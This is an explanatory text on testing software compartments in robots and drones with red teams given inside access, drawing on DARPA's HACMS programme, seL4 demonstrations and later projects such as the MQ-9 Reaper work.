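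The time it takes to move data also limits where a second computer makes sense. Sending one uncompressed image over a gigabit Ethernet link takes about 50 milliseconds, longer than the time between images. Sending a 40,000-byte floor map takes about 0.3 milliseconds. If perception gets its own computer, the designer should connect the cameras directly to it and send only the map to the planner.

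## Testing compartments with attackers, and the results from real vehicles

Compartments are supposed to contain an attacker who has already taken over one component, so a test should start at that point. The testers receive full control inside one compartment and then try to reach anything the boundary policy forbids. An ordinary penetration test starts outside the machine and may never get that far. If testers spend six weeks failing to break into the example robot's voice assistant, they will not have tested the boundary around it.

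### A test for the example robot

The maker would first turn its policy into a list of forbidden results. For the assistant, these would include reading camera images, changing the floor map, writing to the planner's memory, sending speed orders to the wheels, sending recorded speech over the network, and delaying perception. The testers would then get root access to the assistant's virtual machine, along with the source code, design documents and policy. A real attacker could buy the same robot and take it apart, so the maker shouldn't count secrecy as protection.

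Before the test, the maker can store a different random number in each compartment, so that the maker and the testers know in advance what counts as an escape. A tester who can state the planner's number has read the planner's memory, and one who can change the number has written to that memory.

It also helps to run each attack on a second robot with the boundary removed. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the protected robot isn't evidence that the boundary works. Both robots should do their normal jobs during the test, because some kinds of interference appear only when the chip is busy. Their wheels should be off the floor at first.

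| What to record | Example robot | Risk of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Root in the assistant's virtual machine, with all source code | Readers may take a result for an ordinary account as a result for root |
| Time allowed | Six weeks for four people and their AI tools | Nobody can tell a strong boundary from a short test |
| Targets | The list of forbidden results | Testers may skip the hardest ones |
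| Escapes | Every forbidden read, write or command, however brief | The maker may dismiss a partial escape as a glitch |
| Loss of service | The longest delay in each of the other compartments | An attack that only slows the robot goes unnoticed |
| Repetition | The software version, and the results after each update | An old result may not apply to the robot on sale |

An average miss rate can hide a loss of service. Perception should send the planner 18,000 floor maps in ten minutes. Suppose an attack on the shared accelerator makes perception miss 180 of them, or 1%. If the missing maps are scattered, the loss has little effect, because the planner brakes only after three misses in a row. If they are consecutive, the planner gets no new map for six seconds and the robot stops in the aisle.

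Some attacks, such as those that exploit timing, depend on luck, so testers should run them many times. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success on each attempt is probably below 1%, because an attack with a 1% chance would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. This calculation applies only to the attack that the testers tried, not to attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

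The example robot gets 44 software updates a year, so a six-week test after each one would take 264 weeks, or about five years. The maker could instead save every attack as an automatic test, run the whole collection before each release, and bring the experts back when the maker changes the hypervisor, a driver or the policy. It should also bring them back when attackers' tools improve. OpenAI's agents produced 948 working Linux exploits in a ten-day project in 2026, so a boundary that withstood human testers some years ago may need testing again even if its code is the same.

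### The HACMS programme

DARPA tested two aircraft in this way in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. The programme aimed to build vehicle software with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software behaves as its developers specified. One aircraft was a small commercial quadcopter that all the researchers could study. The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter almost 10 metres long that weighs about 2.1 tonnes and can fly with or without a pilot.

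A Red Team of professional penetration testers attacked both aircraft at the start of the programme and again after each of its three 18-month phases. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the testers knew everything about the design and had the source code, but were not allowed to touch the vehicle. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can repeat them against many vehicles at once. It also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

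In the first round, the Red Team had six weeks with the original vehicles. The testers took over the quadcopter in flight and made it ignore its legitimate operator. Cofer and colleagues report that the testers broke into the helicopter within an hour through configuration mistakes and memory errors involving third-party components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to attack, according to DARPA's online case study *HACMS*. The testers moved easily from the first computer they entered to the one that controlled the helicopter's flight, and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

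Both aircraft ended up with a similar layout. A flight computer kept the vehicle stable and controlled its motors or rotors. A separate mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran the camera. Most of the work on compartments concerned the mission computer, because it handled data from outside.

### Three rounds of rebuilding

| Phase | Main changes to the quadcopter | Main changes to Little Bird | Where the testers started |
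|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New operating system, memory-safe flight code, authenticated messages | Existing mission software placed in one Linux virtual machine on seL4 | Outside the vehicle |
| 2 | Second computer added; seL4 separates critical code from the camera software | Flight and camera software split; camera and data recorder put in separate Linux virtual machines | Outside, and then with root inside a Linux virtual machine |
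| 3 | Geofence added, to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area | Geofence added; parts of the flight computer's software rewritten | Non-critical parts on board, including a maintenance device and the camera |

The quadcopter withstood six weeks of remote attack after Phase 1, before it had seL4 or a second computer. The team had rewritten much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, and had proved that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked authentication. The result is good evidence for those two measures but provides very little evidence about compartments. The rebuilt quadcopter had also lost some functions, and only about 80% of its satellite-guided navigation was in place.

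Little Bird's first step, putting the whole system in one virtual machine, did even less for isolation. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by members of the seL4 team, points out that this adds no security or reliability by itself, because every part of the old software can still reach every other part. Its purpose was to let Boeing's engineers then divide the software among several virtual machines, restrict the channels between them, and replace the most important parts with smaller programs that ran directly on seL4.

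Retrofitting Little Bird also required new hardware. Its mission computer had an old Pentium processor without the virtualisation features seL4 needed, so Boeing replaced the computer with one based on an Intel Core i7, according to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final technical report. The flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without seL4's proofs. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

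### Root access next to the flight software

In Phase 2, the HACMS quadcopter's camera software ran in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. It detected objects of a chosen colour, drew a box around each and sent video to the ground over Wi-Fi. This software was the closest thing on the quadcopter to an AI subsystem, although detecting a colour takes far less computing than running a modern neural network.

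This virtual machine could send only the positions of the boxes to the rest of the mission computer. Similarly, the example robot's designer kept camera images inside the perception compartment and let out only a floor map.

The mission computer had to enforce four rules. Only authenticated commands from the ground station could reach the flight computer, nothing else could send it messages, the encryption keys had to stay secret, and the camera software could not influence the flight. A tester can try to break each rule and know whether the attempt succeeded.

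The Red Team received root access to the Linux virtual machine and could run any code there. Fisher and colleagues report that after six weeks the team had neither escaped the virtual machine nor disrupted either aircraft's operation. In one test, the team attacked from inside the quadcopter's virtual machine during a flight and destroyed the camera software, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working.

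This is the programme's best evidence for compartments, because the testers started with the access a successful attacker would have. They didn't have to defeat the radio link's authentication first, so it cannot explain why they got no further. The code on the other side of the boundary also mattered, because a memory error in the program that received data from the virtual machine might have let the testers through even if seL4 had worked perfectly. The team had rewritten that program in Ivory.

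The testers also knew the design better than most attackers would. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they took part in design meetings. This made them collaborators as well, and Cofer and colleagues call them "friendly adversaries". They told the developers about problems so that the next version would be better.

### One attack against two versions of the quadcopter

In April 2017, the team flew the quadcopter twice in a public comparison in Sterling, Virginia, once with unverified software that contained a security flaw and once with the verified software. Both versions kept the camera software in a Linux virtual machine, and the attackers got into it through its Wi-Fi link in both flights.

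In the first flight, the flaw let the attackers read and change memory outside the virtual machine. They replaced the keys that protected the radio link, so the quadcopter accepted commands from their ground station instead of its own. They then ordered it to land in an area designated as hostile territory for the demonstration.

In the second flight, the same memory search found only blank areas. The attackers then started so many programs that the virtual machine crashed, which cut off their own access. The operator lost the camera but could still control the quadcopter. Within seconds, the operator restarted the virtual machine from the ground. The quadcopter landed safely on its own side.

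The first flight served the same purpose as the unprotected robot in the example test, since it proved that the attack could work. It also showed that a virtual machine's protection depends on the software that enforces it. But the comparison used only one flaw, so it doesn't show how often an unverified hypervisor would fail.

For safety, the demonstration aircraft also had a hobby radio controller that could command the flight computer directly, bypassing the mission computer. A finished product might not have this connection. A robot maker that adds an emergency remote control for tests should either remove it before sale or include it in the list of targets.

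### The attacks on Little Bird in flight

The final demonstration took place in Arizona on 9 February 2017, with a safety pilot on board who could take over from the computers. Rockwell Collins describes two prepared attacks, which began in different compartments and met different defences:

| | USB attack | Camera attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepared it | The Red Team | Boeing |
| Where it started | The data recorder's virtual machine | The camera software's virtual machine |
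| What it tried to do | Fold away the camera, so that the mission failed | Lead the helicopter out of its permitted area |
| What stopped it | seL4's memory protection | The geofence |

The USB attack simulated a compromised maintenance device. The Red Team plugged a device into the socket that normally held the data recorder's memory stick, and it tried to send the camera a command to fold away. The attack worked on the original helicopter, which had no protection between its internal components. On the rebuilt helicopter, the malicious software stayed in the data recorder's compartment and never reached the camera.

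The camera attack used a channel that the policy allowed. In one of its flight modes, Little Bird circles whatever point its camera is pointed at, so the camera software must send that location to the flight software. Boeing altered the camera software to report a place near a mountain outside the permitted area, as tampered software from a supplier might. No compartment would have stopped the message, because it came from the right sender over an allowed channel.

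The geofence is a small program that checks the helicopter's position and speed against the edge of a rectangle on the map. When the helicopter is about to cross the edge, the geofence makes it circle in place. It also rejects any route sent from the ground that would cross the edge. The geofence works like the example robot's safety filter. Compartments still helped, because seL4 kept the camera software from altering the geofence.

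Published descriptions of this flight differ. In DARPA's case study, the Red Team tried to hack the helicopter while two test pilots flew it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* also connects the camera attack with the Red Team, while Rockwell Collins credits Boeing with it. The technical report is much more detailed, and Boeing engineers helped write it, so its version is probably more accurate. The difference affects how much the flight proves, because prepared software tries one known path and stops if it fails, while live attackers can change their approach. The six-week tests on the ground were therefore a harder trial of the boundaries than the flight.

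The team tested at least one attack only in a simulator. Little Bird must detect whether it is on the ground, because it uses gentler stability corrections there than in the air. In the simulation, a false "on the ground" signal during flight made the helicopter lose control. The researchers showed that a verified version of the program handled a simulated attack correctly, but they judged it too risky to demonstrate a compromised version near the ground, even with a safety pilot. Robot makers must also choose between simulation and real hardware when they test attacks on balance or braking.

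### The testers' findings and their limits

The Red Team found no exploitable vulnerability in the parts of either aircraft that the researchers had rebuilt. Its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, lists no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components the team assessed in the last phase. The report describes the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack", to a degree rare even in military systems already in use. These findings don't cover the old software inside the Linux virtual machines. The researchers expected that software to have flaws.

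The people who built, managed or paid for the software wrote these accounts, and they had good reasons to present the programme as a success. The accounts quote only short passages from the testers' own report. The technical report does list problems, however, and the largest concerned device drivers. The team had no proofs for the drivers, and hardware makers' data sheets sometimes contained mistakes. In Phase 2, one high-priority communication driver failed to clear its interrupt signal, so the signal sometimes recurred repeatedly. seL4's proofs could not have caught this fault because the driver was outside the kernel.

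The rules also left out several attacks that a robot maker would care about. The researchers treated every authorised command as legitimate, so attacks using a stolen password were out of scope. Radio jamming was also out of scope because nobody can stop an attacker from transmitting. The team could require only that the aircraft respond sensibly when the link failed. The first assessment had also found that any number of ground stations could request Little Bird's data, which might use up all its radio capacity. Each request could be valid, so the remedy was to limit how many were allowed.

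Nor do the results show how much safety came from isolation. The researchers introduced it together with memory-safe code, authentication and new operating systems. To measure it separately, they would have needed four versions of each aircraft:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Without isolation** | The original aircraft | Shows what safer code and authentication achieve |
| **With isolation** | Shows what compartments achieve | The finished aircraft |

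The programme tested the top-left and bottom-right versions thoroughly. The Phase 1 quadcopter, which is close to the top-right version, withstood remote attacks. But its testers didn't have root access inside it, so the result isn't directly comparable with Phase 2.

DARPA also overstates how much mathematical proof contributed to the helicopter's result. In its case study, DARPA says the Red Team was "mathematically guaranteed" to stay inside the camera's partition. But *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists 32-bit Arm as the architecture with the complete set of seL4 proofs, and Little Bird's mission computer used an Intel processor. The escape flaw that the seL4 project fixed in July 2026 was in its unverified x86 code, although the helicopter's version may not have contained it. Even so, the helicopter's isolation rested partly on testing and careful design, which can't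 rule out an escape as a complete proof could.

### The open challenge at DEF CON

On 6 August 2021, DARPA opened the challenge to the public for the first time, inviting anyone at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas to attack the quadcopter. Nobody took it over, according to Ray Richards, the DARPA programme manager quoted in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. As in the Phase 2 tests, the hackers could do whatever they wanted to the camera software. DARPA had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, partly to comply with safety regulations.

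An open challenge brings in people who had no part in the design, unlike the earlier tests. But Air Force Magazine does not report how many people took part or how long they had, and a few hours at a conference would be a much weaker test than six weeks with the source code. A hacker who knew of a valuable flaw might also have preferred to sell it or keep it. The DEF CON result is consistent with the earlier ones but adds only a little to them. No such trial could prove that the software is "unhackable," as the magazine describes it.

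### Unmodified autonomy software on seL4

The camera software in HACMS only reported observations, but a later project put decision-making software inside an seL4 virtual machine. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes a demonstration with RapidEdge, a Collins Aerospace product that lets several drones carry out a mission together. An operator sets the goal and preferences, and the software divides up the work, plans each drone's actions and sends guidance, such as airspeed and angle of bank, to each drone's autopilot. RapidEdge's role is similar to that of the example robot's planner.

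The team ran RapidEdge without changing its code, and it completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. The drones behaved in the simulation as they had in an earlier flight demonstration. Running the code unchanged matters to robot makers because rewriting old software is often the largest cost of adding compartments. It also means a maker could move its existing Linux software onto seL4 first and improve the boundaries later.

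In this demonstration, the software ran on a real development board while another computer simulated the drone, its sensors and everything else. This arrangement, called hardware-in-the-loop simulation, can show that software gives the right commands in time, but it includes the radio interference, vibration and faulty sensors of a real flight only if somebody simulates them.

Two of the RapidEdge applications also ran outside the seL4 board. RapidEdge needs several processor cores to reach the speed Collins wants, but seL4's multicore support was still in development, and the two applications didn't fit on the single core available. The team planned to move them onto the board later by splitting RapidEdge between two virtual machines on separate cores.

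Cofer lists strong isolation and a single, tightly controlled interface among the benefits, but reports no attack test. The layout resembles Little Bird after Phase 1, with almost everything in one virtual machine. The boundary could keep a hijacked RapidEdge away from other programs on the board, but it would not stop a flaw in one part of RapidEdge from spreading to the rest. An attacker who controlled the planning software could also still send the autopilot bad guidance through the permitted interface. The team intended to add firewalls, a monitor for unusual behaviour and a separate virtual machine for new functions, which would give testers much more to examine.

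### Ground robots and telematics units

Work in 2026 has moved closer to ordinary robot software. According to the seL4 summit's abstracts, the ARSENAL project is building a secure version of ROS 2 for US Army ground vehicles and has early working versions of two designs. One runs ROS 2 with a reduced Linux system in a compartment on seL4, which should make existing programs easier to move. The other runs ROS 2 and its messaging software directly on seL4, which removes Linux from that part of the system but requires more changes.

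Another team has put seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a small robot that police and soldiers throw into buildings to see what is inside. An opponent could easily pick up such a robot and take it apart, so a realistic test would have to include the physical attacks that HACMS excluded. The abstracts for the two projects describe designs and demonstrations but give no results from tests with attackers.

Researchers at Kansas State University and other teams in the INSPECTA project are adding AI agents to HAMR, the tool that generates seL4 compartments from a model. The agents help to write models, component code and tests, while HAMR generates monitors that check a component's behaviour as it runs. Such monitors could give testers a better record of what happened during an attack. They would also be a target, since an attacker who switched one off would leave less evidence.

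A test of CHERI should be designed around a different risk. AutoCHERI applied Arm's Morello board to a telematics unit, which connects a car to outside services over the mobile network. Fisher and colleagues use a 2011 case to explain why this unit attracts attackers. Researchers broke into a car by phoning its telematics unit, and could then replace the software meant to check who was calling.

Testers could attack a memory error in a unit that handles mobile messages to find out whether CHERI's pointer checks can prevent a break-in. To test the compartments, they would need to start with control of the message-handling code and try to reach the unit's keys, update software and CAN bus connection. Stopping the break-in may not show whether the compartments would contain an attacker who already controls that code.

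### The MQ-9 Reaper project

DARPA's next large aircraft trial involves the MQ-9 Reaper, a military drone already in service. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced in June 2025 that the US Air Force would apply formal methods to the drone's software for about 24 months, until about mid-2027. The Reaper's maker, General Atomics, has a large body of old code, and testing a typical software upgrade for such a system can take 12 to 18 months.

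The plan differs from HACMS. The tools build models of the software's behaviour from its existing source code and look for faults in them, so developers don't have to rewrite the code first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* reports that the project will analyse past versions of the Reaper's software to see whether the tools find flaws that ordinary testing missed. Neither announcement mentions new compartments. A good result would therefore be evidence that the tools improve fault-finding, but it wouldn't show whether the Reaper could contain an attacker who exploited a remaining fault.

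The wider programme could produce more useful evidence. Three more demonstrations are planned, with the Army, the Navy and a joint team from NASA and the Space Force. According to MeriTalk, DARPA is offering to pay for Red Team assessments before and after each set of changes. If the testers have the same access and time in both rounds, DARPA could measure the improvement instead of only reporting that the second attack failed.

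DARPA's claims have also become more cautious. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS and was directing the responsible DARPA office in 2025, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a skilled and well-funded attacker "can probably still break in" to software built with formal methods. She expects the methods to make break-ins much harder and give defenders more time to respond.
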